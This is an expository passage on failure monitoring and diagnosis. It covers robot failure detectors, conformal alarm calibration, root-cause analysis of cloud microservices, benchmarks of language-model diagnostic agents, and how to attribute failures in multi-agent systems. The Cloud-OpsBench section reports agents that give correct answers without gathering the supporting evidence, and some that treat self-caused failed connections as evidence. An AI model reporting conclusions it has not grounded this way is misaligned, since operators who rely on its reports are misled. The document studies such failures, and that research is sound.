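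Liu and colleagues also trained SAFE with different labels. The original labels mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, while the new ones rise gradually from 0 to 1. With the original labels, SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 80% on OpenVLA, compared with 77% for ReAP. But its alarms came on average 93% of the way through the run, counting missed failures as 100%. ReAP's advantage on this policy is therefore that it warns earlier.

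#### Two real arms

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on a real two-armed robot, with 40 runs of each of three tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth (compared with 69% for SAFE), 90% for stacking plates (89% for SAFE) and 80% for picking up cubes (68% for SAFE). For the plates, ReAP's published scores imply that its average alarm came about a fifth of the way through a failed run, with false alarms on at most 20% of successful runs. The study doesn't report when the failures actually began, so we can't tell how much warning the robot had.

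### Setting the alarm threshold

All these monitors produce a score, so engineers must choose a threshold above which it triggers an alarm. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold using scores from successful runs, without assuming that they follow any particular distribution.

Suppose engineers have 99 successful runs and want false alarms on no more than 5% of future successes. They record the highest score from each run and sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest. For *M* runs and a target rate δ, the threshold is the score at position

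⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here this is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because the next successful run, if it comes from the same conditions as the other 99, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. Its score exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. The 5% covers the whole run because each run is represented by its highest score. If engineers instead set a separate 5% threshold for each of 20 independent moments, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one alarm.

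SAFE varies its threshold over time, because a normal score may be higher when the gripper touches an object than when it moves through empty space. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a monitor based on activations. Both methods calibrate the whole threshold curve together so that the limit still applies to the run.

#### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. For nine in ten of those sets, the actual false alarm rate would be between about 2% and 9%. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 runs. Agia and colleagues had only 10 successful runs for calibration on the real chair task, so the formula calls for the 11th smallest score, which doesn't exist.

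Combining monitors weakens the guarantee, because each one adds false alarms. Two monitors, each with a 5% limit, can together raise false alarms on up to 10% of successful runs. Liu and colleagues set each part of ReAP to a nominal 15% limit, and in one test the combination raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs, or 28%. With π0, it did so on 3 of 90, or about 3%. They claim no formal guarantee, partly because they leave out the formula's small correction for the number of runs.

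The guarantee also lapses when the environment changes, because the argument about ranks requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. With different lighting or a larger box, even successful runs may tend to score higher, so they are no longer equally likely to have any rank. This happened to the embedding monitors in the box task, whose false alarm rate rose from at most 5% to 100%. The false alarm rate of Sentinel's disagreement signal stayed at 6–7%, but the calibration did not guarantee this.

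Calibration on successful runs also does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will detect. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms. To guarantee a detection rate, engineers would need examples of failure, and future failures would have to resemble them.

### Training with and without failures

Successful runs are easier to collect than failed ones, since a policy's demonstrations already provide them. Examples of failure require a robot to drop things, spill things or get stuck many times. The argument for collecting them is that a monitor trained only on successes can't learn to tell a harmless new situation from a real problem.

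A failed run is also hard to label. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when it puts the carrot in a bowl. Park and colleagues point out that labelling the entire run as a failure trains a monitor to treat the good grasp as a failure too. Their method instead trains the monitor so that its highest failure score in a failed run exceeds its highest in a successful run. It also finds the point in a failed run where the score rises most sharply, and trains the monitor to give higher scores after that point than before it. The monitor can then learn roughly when failures begin without anyone marking the moment.

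Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. SAFE learned from 300 successes and 300 failures, and their probe learned from only the same 300 successes. SAFE separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the probe. Both scored 0.90 on tasks left out of training. SAFE was better at identifying the individual moments after a failure on those new tasks, scoring 0.87 against the probe's 0.79.

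On the real arm, monitors trained only on successes did better. The table gives the AUROC for identifying moments after a failure. LogpZO, a distance monitor, measures how unusual the policy's activations are.

| Real task | Progress probe (successes only) | LogpZO (successes only) | SAFE (successes and failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Put knife in bowl | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
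| Pick up one of two stacked utensils | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Move open candy bag | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Move open coffee bag | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Mean of the six scores | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The paper gives averages of 0.78, 0.69 and 0.73, which don't match its scores for the individual tasks. The probe ranks first by the paper's averages, but LogpZO ranks first by the means in the table. Oddly, the probe's score for coffee beans also rose from 0.26 to 0.84 when the researchers left that task out of training. With only 20 runs per task, these results are too unstable to rank the monitors.

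Training a monitor on examples of failure doesn't solve the problem of new tasks either. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other three, where its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 65% for SAFE and 66% for a distance monitor trained only on successes. In these tests, examples of failure helped most on tasks the monitor had been trained on.

### Finding the faulty part of a perception system

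An alarm from any of these monitors shows that an attempt is probably failing, but not why. When a robot's software consists of separate modules, engineers can narrow down the cause by checking the modules against each other. As in de Kleer and Williams's circuit, each disagreement gives a conflict, meaning a set of modules that cannot all be working correctly.

Suppose a car has a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, each with its own program for detecting obstacles. The laser scanner and the radar both report an obstacle 30 m ahead, but the camera's program reports a clear road.

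| Check | Result | Parts that cannot all be working |
|---|---|---|
| Camera against laser scanner | Disagree | Camera, laser scanner and their two programs |
| Camera against radar | Disagree | Camera, radar and their two programs |
| Laser scanner against radar | Agree | None identified |

Only the camera and its program belong to both conflicts, so a single fault in either would explain the results. The other explanations require two faults, such as a false echo in the radar and a matching error in the laser scanner. To find out whether the camera or its program is at fault, the car can run a second detection program on the same image. If the second program finds the obstacle, the original program is the likely cause. If it also finds nothing, a problem with the image becomes more likely, unless both programs were trained on data that lacked this type of obstacle.

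Comparing reports over time can also reveal errors. If the camera's program reports a parked lorry in one image and nothing a tenth of a second later, at least one of the reports must be wrong, because a lorry cannot disappear that quickly. Engineers also need to consider that sensors may be misaligned, because a camera knocked out of position can produce perfect images and still put every obstacle in the wrong place.

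Modules can agree and still be wrong. Fog can hide an obstacle from both a camera and a laser scanner, and their programs would then both report a clear road. If the radar detects the obstacle, a simple majority vote would reject the only correct report.

These checks are hard to apply to a vision-language-action model, which turns images into movements without producing a list of obstacles to compare. ReAP's two parts give a limited clue about the cause of a failure. If only the detector raises an alarm, the scene already looks wrong, while an alarm from the predictor alone suggests a problem with the proposed action. In one set of OpenVLA runs, the predictor alone detected 17 failures and the detector alone detected 4. Neither alarm shows whether the policy misread the image or chose a bad movement.

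### What laboratory tests leave out

In all these experiments, researchers chose the tasks and most of the disturbances. Agia and colleagues, for example, changed the sizes and positions of objects. Their robots did not encounter a person walking through the workspace, a dirty lens or a worn gripper, so the results don't show how the monitors would respond to these. The tests also didn't include deliberate hardware faults, although a deployed robot needs to distinguish a weak motor from a bad policy before it chooses a repair.

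The real-robot tests are also small. Sentinel detected all 10 failures in the chair task and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as about 70%, and the rate of false alarms could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Half the runs in that test were failures, but failures would probably be rarer in everyday use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false, as with the rover and satellite monitors.

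Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms but let the robot carry on, so that they could compare all the monitors fairly on the same runs. As with recorded telemetry, this left open whether an alarm would have come in time to save the task. Saving the task also depends on how the robot responds to the alarm. Stopping an arm while it holds a full cup may be safe, but stopping it halfway through pouring may cause a spill.

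## Experiments on software: tracing failures in cloud services and language-model agents

The robot monitors warned that an attempt was failing but usually did not identify the cause. In a large online service, a single fault can set off alarms in many components at once, and the hard part is finding where the fault started.

Companies often build cloud services from *microservices*, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. One application often has hundreds of them, according to *Anomaly Detection and Failure Root Cause Analysis in (Micro)Service-Based Cloud Applications* (Soldani and Brogi, 2021). A microservice can fail on its own or because a service it depends on has failed. The cause can also be outside the software, such as a sudden rush of customers.

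Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, show why the speed of diagnosis matters with a standard formula:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

If a service has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 30 days and a mean time to repair (MTTR) of two hours, it is available 99.72% of the time. Cutting the MTTR to one hour raises availability to 99.86% and halves the time customers spend without the service.

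### How a fault spreads

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in an online shop. The shop's website calls a service named "cart", which calls another named "inventory" to check stock. When inventory refused cart's connections, cart returned an error to the website. Engineers can use four main kinds of evidence to trace a fault like this.

| Evidence | What it contains | What it would show in the shop |
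|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Measurements over time, such as processor use and error rates | More errors in the website and cart |
| Logs | Messages that each service writes about events | "Connection refused" messages from cart |
| Request traces | The path of one customer's request, linked by a shared ID | A path that breaks off at cart's call to inventory |
| Dependency graph | Which services call which, and often which machine each runs on | Website → cart → inventory |

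Errors spread from the service being called back to its caller, so an investigator can start at the website and follow the failing calls to inventory. Many programs automate this by building a graph from the data and scoring each part by how well it would explain the failure.

The logs have to be compared with those from normal operation. Cart logged 609 "connection refused" messages during the incident, but it had also logged 43 in the period before. Successful stock checks changed more clearly, falling from 3,205 to zero.

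### Why correlation can blame a victim

A simple method ranks services as possible causes by how closely their errors follow the errors that customers get. Cart's errors would rise and fall with the website's, giving a correlation close to 1. Inventory rejects calls before handling them, so it may record no errors. The ranking would then put cart above inventory, even though inventory caused cart's errors.

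A program that follows the graph to the last service with an alarm would also stop at the cart service. To avoid this, it has to treat missing activity as evidence of a fault, since a service that normally handles thousands of calls should not suddenly have none.

Large changes can mislead in a similar way. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that identified a host computer as the cause of a failure because its count of network errors had jumped the most, though that count was always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in a container (an isolated package of running software). A measurement there had changed less in absolute terms but was far from its usual near-zero level. One remedy is to divide each change by the measurement's normal variation, as the five-deviation rule does for satellite telemetry.

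Engineers, too, can mistake an incidental anomaly for the cause of a failure. In an incident at a large cloud provider, an engineer noticed that active database sessions had dropped from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it had not helped. Processor use in another container had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that container restored the service. Huang and colleagues report that the drop in sessions was incidental.

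Traces can avoid some of these errors, but only if the fault shows up in calls between services. Scheinert and colleagues injected four kinds of fault into a service that runs language models on eight machines with graphics processors, and tested 24 diagnostic methods. Methods that combined several kinds of evidence were the most accurate. The success of those using only metrics depended on the fault, and the two using only traces largely failed. Much of the work in such a system happens inside one service, or passes between processors over links that ordinary traces don't record.

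### Language models as investigators

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests whether language models can use telemetry to find the root causes of software failures. It contains 335 failures from three business systems, with over 68 GB of data. Depending on the question, the model has to identify the faulty component, the reason for the failure, the time it started to within a minute, or some combination of these.

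When the benchmark came out in January 2025, the best entry solved 11.34% of cases. It used RCA-Agent, a program designed for the benchmark, in which a language model directs an investigation and writes code to analyse the data. Huang and colleagues have since found that newer models do much better. They also tested Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which has no special procedure for diagnosis.

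| Program | Language model | Year | OpenRCA cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA-Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 11.3% |
| RCA-Agent | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 31.8% |
| RCA-Agent | GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 36.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 44.9% |
| Codex | GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 46.1% |

The comparison across years is approximate because different teams ran the tests. Huang and colleagues conclude that general agents now often beat specialised ones, but on OpenRCA this was true for only two of their four models. The two kinds scored about the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the specialised RCA-Agent led by 28.0% to 20.2% with DeepSeek-V4. The general agents' advantage was much clearer on RCAEval, a benchmark that RCA-Agent was not designed for.

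#### Knowledge of the particular system

Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to unfamiliarity with the system, such as not knowing which measurements are always erratic. They built a program that extracts lessons from past diagnoses and checks them before reusing them. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks rose from 36.1% to 59.0%.

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested the effect of such knowledge more directly. They extracted the unusual readings once and gave them to every version of their program. A second agent, given the correct answers, reconstructed the evidence for each cause and compared it with the first agent's reasoning. Gopal and Krishnan turned these comparisons into rules for telling faults apart, then tried the rules on another installation of the same system.

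The number of cases solved rose from 11 (14.10%) to 28 (35.90%). Rules that a model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements reached 19.23%, so most of the benefit came from the worked cases. But the two installations had the same layout and kinds of fault, so the experiment doesn't show that the rules would help on an unfamiliar system.

Gopal and Krishnan also removed a five-step procedure from the agent's instructions. The number of solved cases rose from 11 to 22, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One step was to favour the anomaly that started first. Causes come before effects, but the metrics have only one reading a minute, so a fault can spread through several services between two readings.

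#### Free investigation against fixed procedures

Bi and colleagues found stronger evidence against fixed procedures. They compared five published diagnostic agents with three simple ways of using a language model on 90 cases from eight public datasets. The simple methods were a single call with a package of evidence, an agent that writes database queries, and Codex.

Averaged over three mid-priced models from 2026, the simple methods ranked a true root cause first in 65–77% of cases, compared with 16–53% for the published agents and 6–39% for statistical and causal methods. One published agent chose from a set of written procedures and never read the logs if the chosen procedure had no step for it. Asking models to reason for longer changed accuracy by a few points at most but took up to seven times as long.

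These scores are higher than those on OpenRCA partly because the task was easier. An answer only had to identify the right component, and the researchers had excluded cases with no visible evidence of the fault. They had to rebuild three of the five published agents from written descriptions, which may have put those agents at a disadvantage.

Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that scores vary enough between systems that an average can hide which method suits which system. Results also depend on the task. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests diagnosis on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, and every frontier model scored below 50% at its release in May.

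### Checking the evidence behind an answer

An agent can name the right cause by guessing from a typical symptom. To detect such guesses, *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores the evidence an agent collects as well as its answer.

Their benchmark has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two test applications, OnlineBoutique with 11 microservices and TrainTicket with 41. The researchers injected each fault into a running system, confirmed its effects, and stored the output of 12 diagnostic tools, such as those that read a log or test a connection. An agent chooses which tool to use and what to inspect, then receives the stored output. This gives every agent the same incident, whereas the same fault injected twice into a live system may differ in severity and duration.

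For each case, the researchers listed the facts that an investigation should establish. In one, a service had no working copies to send requests to, because it looked for two labels and its copies carried only one of them. The required evidence was

M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)]

The service had no copies attached (M₁). It looked for a pair of labels (M₂) that didn't match the label on the copies (M₃). A configuration file contained both the labels the service looked for and the label on the copies (M₄). An agent that establishes only M₁ and M₂ may guess that there is a mismatch, but it hasn't compared the labels. An engineer would need that comparison to decide whether to correct the service's labels or the copies' label.

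The table gives results for five of the eleven models. An answer counts as correct only if it correctly identifies both the component and the type of fault.

| Model | OnlineBoutique: correct | OnlineBoutique: complete evidence | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 56% | 42% |
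| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |

GPT-5 gave a correct answer with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases, about half of its correct answers there. The small model Qwen3-14B collected all the evidence but gave a wrong answer in 21.7% of cases.

A low evidence score could mean that the researchers had overlooked a valid route to the answer, so they checked 100 correct but incomplete investigations by hand. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message without tracing its source. In another 22, the evidence still allowed other explanations. The other 5 had reached the cause by a valid route missing from the list.

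In one case, an agent correctly reported that someone had added a delay to a service's code. Response times had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, but a slow network could have caused the same increase, and the agent never opened the code, which contained an explicit three-second pause.

#### Where the agents went wrong

Agents often mistook services affected by a failure for its cause. When TrainTicket's shared database failed, some agents identified the services whose logs contained the database errors as the cause. Others created false evidence, for example by testing a connection on the wrong port and treating the failed connection as part of the incident.

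Faults that slow a service without producing an error message were the hardest to diagnose. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones, and none of the hard ones. The best model diagnosed 29% of the hard cases. GPT-5 and several other models in the study date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

The program around the model greatly affected how often the agent collected complete evidence. With GLM-5.1 as the model and a limit of 50 tool calls, a basic agent did so in 38% of TrainTicket cases and Codex in 81%. The share of correct answers rose less, from 55% to 67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that future agents could choose each query by expected information gain, the principle behind the entropy rule.

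The same gap between answers and evidence appears in other benchmarks. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that a large share of correct answers on OpenRCA 2.0 were not adequately grounded. It also cites a study of coding agents in which 0.5–23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, reached the solution by a chaotic or unverified process.

### When a wrong explanation gets a good score

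Some researchers ask models for a written explanation instead of a component's name. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. A model reads a description of an incident and predicts its root cause and how engineers dealt with it. The companies published the reports after resolving the incidents, so the researchers removed sentences that gave away the answer. Some hindsight may remain, because engineers who know the cause tend to describe the symptoms that point to it.

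Free-text diagnoses are hard to score. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, point out that many studies measure how similar a model's explanation is to an engineer's, which can hide partly wrong diagnoses. Suppose the engineer's explanation of the shop's failure is "Cart failed because inventory refused its connections." A model's explanation that was identical except for naming the wrong service in place of inventory could still score well.

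| Model's explanation | Share of its words found in the engineer's | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory failed because cart refused its connections. | 7 of 7 | No |
| Inventory stopped accepting calls, which broke cart. | 2 of 7 | Yes |

The wrong explanation gets a perfect word-overlap score even though it reverses cause and effect. Measures that compare meaning handle paraphrases better, but they can still give a high score to two sentences on the same subject that disagree about the cause.

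Riddell and colleagues avoid this by asking separately for the component, the type of fault and the path by which it spread. They gave six openly available models a list of alerts and a map of the system instead of raw telemetry, so that mistakes in handling data would not obscure mistakes in reasoning. In 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, they identified 16 common kinds of reasoning error and studied which of them predicted a wrong answer. A language model labelled the errors, and people rated its judgments. The labels therefore depend on another model's reasoning, although labelling every run by hand would be impractical at this scale.

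### When the agents themselves fail

Language-model agents also need diagnosis. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles work on one task, for example by searching the web, running code and checking results. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) divides the problems of these systems into those within one agent, such as an invented fact or a badly formed command, and those between agents, such as a poorly divided task or an endless chain of delegation. Ordinary software monitoring misses many of these problems because every program can run without an error while the system produces a wrong answer.

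*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first major benchmark for identifying which agent and step caused a failure. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total annotating them and were unsure about 15–30% of their own first judgments.

The researchers asked language models to find the same agent and step in three ways:

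- The model reads the whole log at once.
- The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step where it occurred. On logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%.

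#### Logs with the inputs included

Who&When records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. If an agent answers the wrong question, the log may not show whether it misread its instructions or received the wrong ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the missing inputs make at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably.

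Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems, with complete inputs and a copy of each system that researchers can rerun. The table gives average accuracy for an agent that searches the log and for a version that also reruns the system from a suspect step to test its diagnosis.

| Evidence | Correct answer to the task provided? | Responsible agent | Responsible step |
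|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete log | No | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Complete log and re-runs | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Complete log and re-runs | No | 60.6% | 27.6% |

When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy with the correct answer provided fell to 54% for identifying the right agent and 17% for identifying the right step. This is good evidence that missing inputs matter, because the failures were otherwise the same. Re-running the system helped less, finding the right step in about six more of the 220 failures.

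The tested models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models outperform, so the scores are probably lower than what is now possible. The scores also can't be compared directly with those from Who&When, partly because the two benchmarks define the responsible step differently.

### Which step was responsible?

Zhang and colleagues look for a *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If τ is the record of a run, Z(τ) is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a successful one. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

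Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

where τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the run with that mistake corrected. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest is the responsible step.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the task can still be saved until that agent misses it.

Suppose a user asks five agents for the price of three tickets to a museum in Paris. A ticket costs €15, so the correct answer is €45.

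| Step | Agent | Action | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the ticket price, but says the museum is in Lyon | Yes, but the searcher finds the right museum anyway |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports a price of €12 from an old web page | Yes |
| 3 | Calculator | Multiplies 3 by €12 and gets €36 | No |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the total without opening the museum's website, although checking prices is its job | Yes |
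| 5 | Writer | Sends the user the answer €36 | No, given what it received |

Correcting only step 1 leaves the final answer wrong, because the searcher still finds the old price. Correcting step 2 gives €45 even if the checker remains careless, so the searcher made the earliest decisive error. But failure was not yet inevitable after step 2, since a careful checker would have caught the wrong price. The checker is therefore responsible, at step 4, under Chen and colleagues' definition.

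Both definitions depend on what happens in the imagined run. Zhang and colleagues' formal description allows the actions after a correction to change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting step 1 would also lead to success, because the searcher and checker would then do everything right. Even the harmless mistake about Lyon would count as decisive. The definition gives the more sensible answer, step 2, only if later agents keep their own faults and merely respond to the corrected input.

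The point at which a failure becomes inevitable also depends on each agent's duties. The writer could have looked up the price before replying, and if that possibility counted, the failure would not have been inevitable until step 5. Chen and colleagues exclude it because checking prices is not the writer's job. Their definition therefore works best when the designers have clearly stated what each agent must do.

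Language models can respond differently to the same input, so measuring how much each step raised the chance of failure may be more accurate. Suppose a searcher agent returns a wrong price and a checker agent misses it. If the checker catches 70% of wrong prices, the searcher's mistake raised the chance of failure from zero to 30% and the checker's raised it from 30% to 100%, so the checker contributed more. If the checker catches only 20%, the searcher's mistake raised the chance to 80%, so the searcher contributed more. Estimating these chances would require re-running each failed task many times.

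The choice of definition affects the repair. A developer who blames the searcher would have it check the date of each page. One who blames the checker would require it to open the museum's website, which would also catch wrong prices that arise in other ways. A developer might do both, but a benchmark that accepts only one step as the answer marks the other as wrong.

### Diagnosis after the failure or during the run

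Nearly all of these results come from failures that had already ended. OpenRCA, the comparison by Bi and colleagues, and Who&When all use finished recordings. Agents in Cloud-OpsBench choose what to inspect, but the system is frozen, so they can't restart a service to see whether the problem goes away. The re-runs in TraceElephant also begin only after a task has failed. Soldani and Brogi would call these re-runs debugging, since they reserve "root cause analysis" for methods that don't run the application again. Artificial Analysis and IBM describe the task in ITBench-AA as diagnosing live systems.

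A diagnostic component working during a run doesn't have the correct answer to the task, so the TraceElephant scores obtained without that answer are more relevant. It also has no record of later steps, which both definitions of the responsible step rely on. After step 2 in the museum example, it could report that the price looks out of date, but it couldn't determine whether the checker would catch the mistake.

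The method that reads one step at a time comes closest to diagnosis during a run because it never uses later steps. On TraceElephant, without being given the correct answer, it identified the responsible agent in 54.0% of failures and the responsible step in 12.5%. These figures come from replaying logs of failed tasks, so they don't measure how often the method would raise false alarms on successful runs. That rate would determine whether operators could leave it on.

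## Simulation and decision theory: choosing a response

After an alarm, a system has to choose a response even if several possible causes remain. One option is to carry on as before, which has its own risks. The table shows what a rover could do after measuring an unusually high motor current.

| Response | What the rover would do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and watch | Drive on and check the current more often | A real fault gets worse |
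| Retry | Restart the motor controller and drive again | The new attempt does more damage |
| Switch to a spare | Use a backup current sensor | The original sensor was healthy |
| Reconfigure | Take load off the suspect wheel | The other wheels wear out sooner |
| Replan | Choose a flatter route or skip a destination | The rover gives up science for a fault it doesn't have |
| Enter a fallback | Stop and wait in a safe mode | It loses time, or stops in a dangerous place |
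| Ask a person | Send the data to Earth | The answer comes too late |

### The response with the lowest expected loss

Decision theory offers a rule for choosing. The program estimates how bad each response would be under each candidate, averages these losses using the candidates' probabilities, and picks the response with the lowest average:

L(a) = Σ pᵢ · loss(a, i)

Here *a* is a response and pᵢ is the probability of candidate *i*. "Nothing is broken" counts as a candidate. The probabilities come from the diagnosis, but engineers have to supply the losses.

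Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rover's motor is failing. If the rover stops, it loses one day of work. Driving on with a healthy motor loses nothing, but driving on with a failing one counts as a loss of 100 days because the rover may lose the wheel. The rover can also run a test that takes 0.2 days and shows for certain whether the motor is failing, then stop or drive on accordingly.

| Response | Loss if the motor is failing (5%) | Loss if it is healthy (95%) | Expected loss |
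|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Test, then stop or drive on | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The motor is probably healthy, so a program that picked the best response to the most likely candidate would drive on, which is the worst option. With these losses, stopping is better than driving on whenever the probability of a fault is above 1%.

#### When to stop testing

Without the test, the rover's best option is to stop, which loses one day. If it could learn the motor's condition without spending any time, its expected loss would fall to 0.05 days. The information therefore saves an expected 0.95 days, and since the test takes 0.2 days, running it saves a net 0.75 days. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, calls this net saving the expected net value of information.

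The test is the best option when the probability of a fault is between about 0.2% and 80%. Below that range, the rover should drive on. Above it, the rover should stop at once, because the test would probably only confirm the fault.

Real tests are less reliable. Suppose the test misses 10% of failing motors but never raises a false alarm. After one clean result, the probability of a fault is 0.52%, and driving on would lose 0.52 days on average. Running a second, independent test first lowers the average loss to 0.26 days, including the time the test takes. After two clean results, the probability of a fault is 0.05%, and driving on would lose 0.05 days on average. A third test would take 0.2 days and could save at most 0.05, so the rover should drive.

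The entropy rule can lead to a different choice, because it favors any test that separates the candidates. A test that distinguishes a worn motor from a broken gear reduces entropy, but if the rover would stop driving that wheel in either case, the result doesn't help it choose a response. A fixed stopping threshold, such as a probability of .9 for one candidate, can be unsafe because it ignores the losses. In the rover example, "healthy" starts with a probability of .95, so the rover would stop diagnosing before it ran any tests.

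The losses are estimates, so engineers should check whether the choice depends on them. If a failing motor caused a loss of 10 days instead of 100, driving on would have an expected loss of 0.5 days, but testing would still be best at 0.25 days.

### Troubleshooting with tests and repairs

When a machine can be repaired, the aim is to get it working at the lowest cost, which may not require identifying the cause first. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) describes a program that can test a part, repair one or call for service at each step. A repair also serves as a test, because the program checks afterwards whether the machine works.

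If exactly one part is faulty and the costs don't depend on the order of repairs, the program can find the best order by dividing the probability that each repair will fix the machine by the cost of that repair, then ranking the repairs from the highest ratio to the lowest. Kalagnanam and Henrion prove the equivalent rule for tests and compare it with the rules of experienced motorcycle mechanics. The table shows one mechanic's estimates for an engine that idles badly because of its carburettor.

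| Possible cause | Probability | Minutes to test | Mechanic's order | Order by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed setting | .263 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged jet | .105 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | .526 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from a pump | .105 | 30 | 4 | 4 |

The mechanic's order takes 50 minutes on average to find the fault, and the order by ratio takes 32. Across five symptoms and two mechanics, the ratio rule cut the expected time by an average of 14%. It was still faster when the estimates were wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5. These times are calculated from the mechanics' estimates, and nobody timed a repair. One mechanic accepted the new order, but the other rejected it because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine.

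Heckerman and colleagues treat calling for service as a repair that always works but costs more. If a call costs $150 and the best remaining repair costs $20 with a 10% chance of success, the program divides each option's chance of success by its cost. The result is 1/150, or 0.0067, for the call and 0.1/20, or 0.005, for the repair, so the program should call. A robot can use the same comparison to decide when to ask a person.

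Even a machine with five parts and three possible observations can have nearly 340,000 outcomes, so Heckerman and colleagues' program, like the entropy rule, looks only one observation ahead and assumes that only repairs will follow. On 1,000 simulated car faults, its troubleshooting cost $154 on average, compared with $298 for repairing parts in a fixed order, starting with those cheapest to inspect, and $457 for a random order. Knowing the true cause from the start would have lowered the average only to $127. The program had an advantage because it used the same probabilities that generated the faults.

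#### Changes that can be undone

A person who can't print to a network printer may try printing to a local one. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013), written in the 1990s, adds such temporary changes to the list of possible actions. The paper's program changes the configuration, observes what happens, changes it back and then plans the repairs.

In their example, starting with repairs takes 13.62 minutes on average. The alternative is to change a setting first and try printing locally. This succeeds with probability .42, and success mostly rules out the computer as the cause, leaving 7.07 minutes of expected work. If it fails, the expected work is 13.83 minutes. Including two minutes to change the setting and restore it, this plan takes 12.98 minutes on average. In simulation, allowing such changes reduced the average repair time from 14.4 to 13.4 minutes.

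The program has to combine "cannot print", observed before the change, with "can print", observed after it. These contradict each other in an ordinary model of one moment, so Breese and Heckerman use two copies of the model, one for each configuration, and assume that the parts are in the same condition in both. A successful local print then gives information about the original problem.

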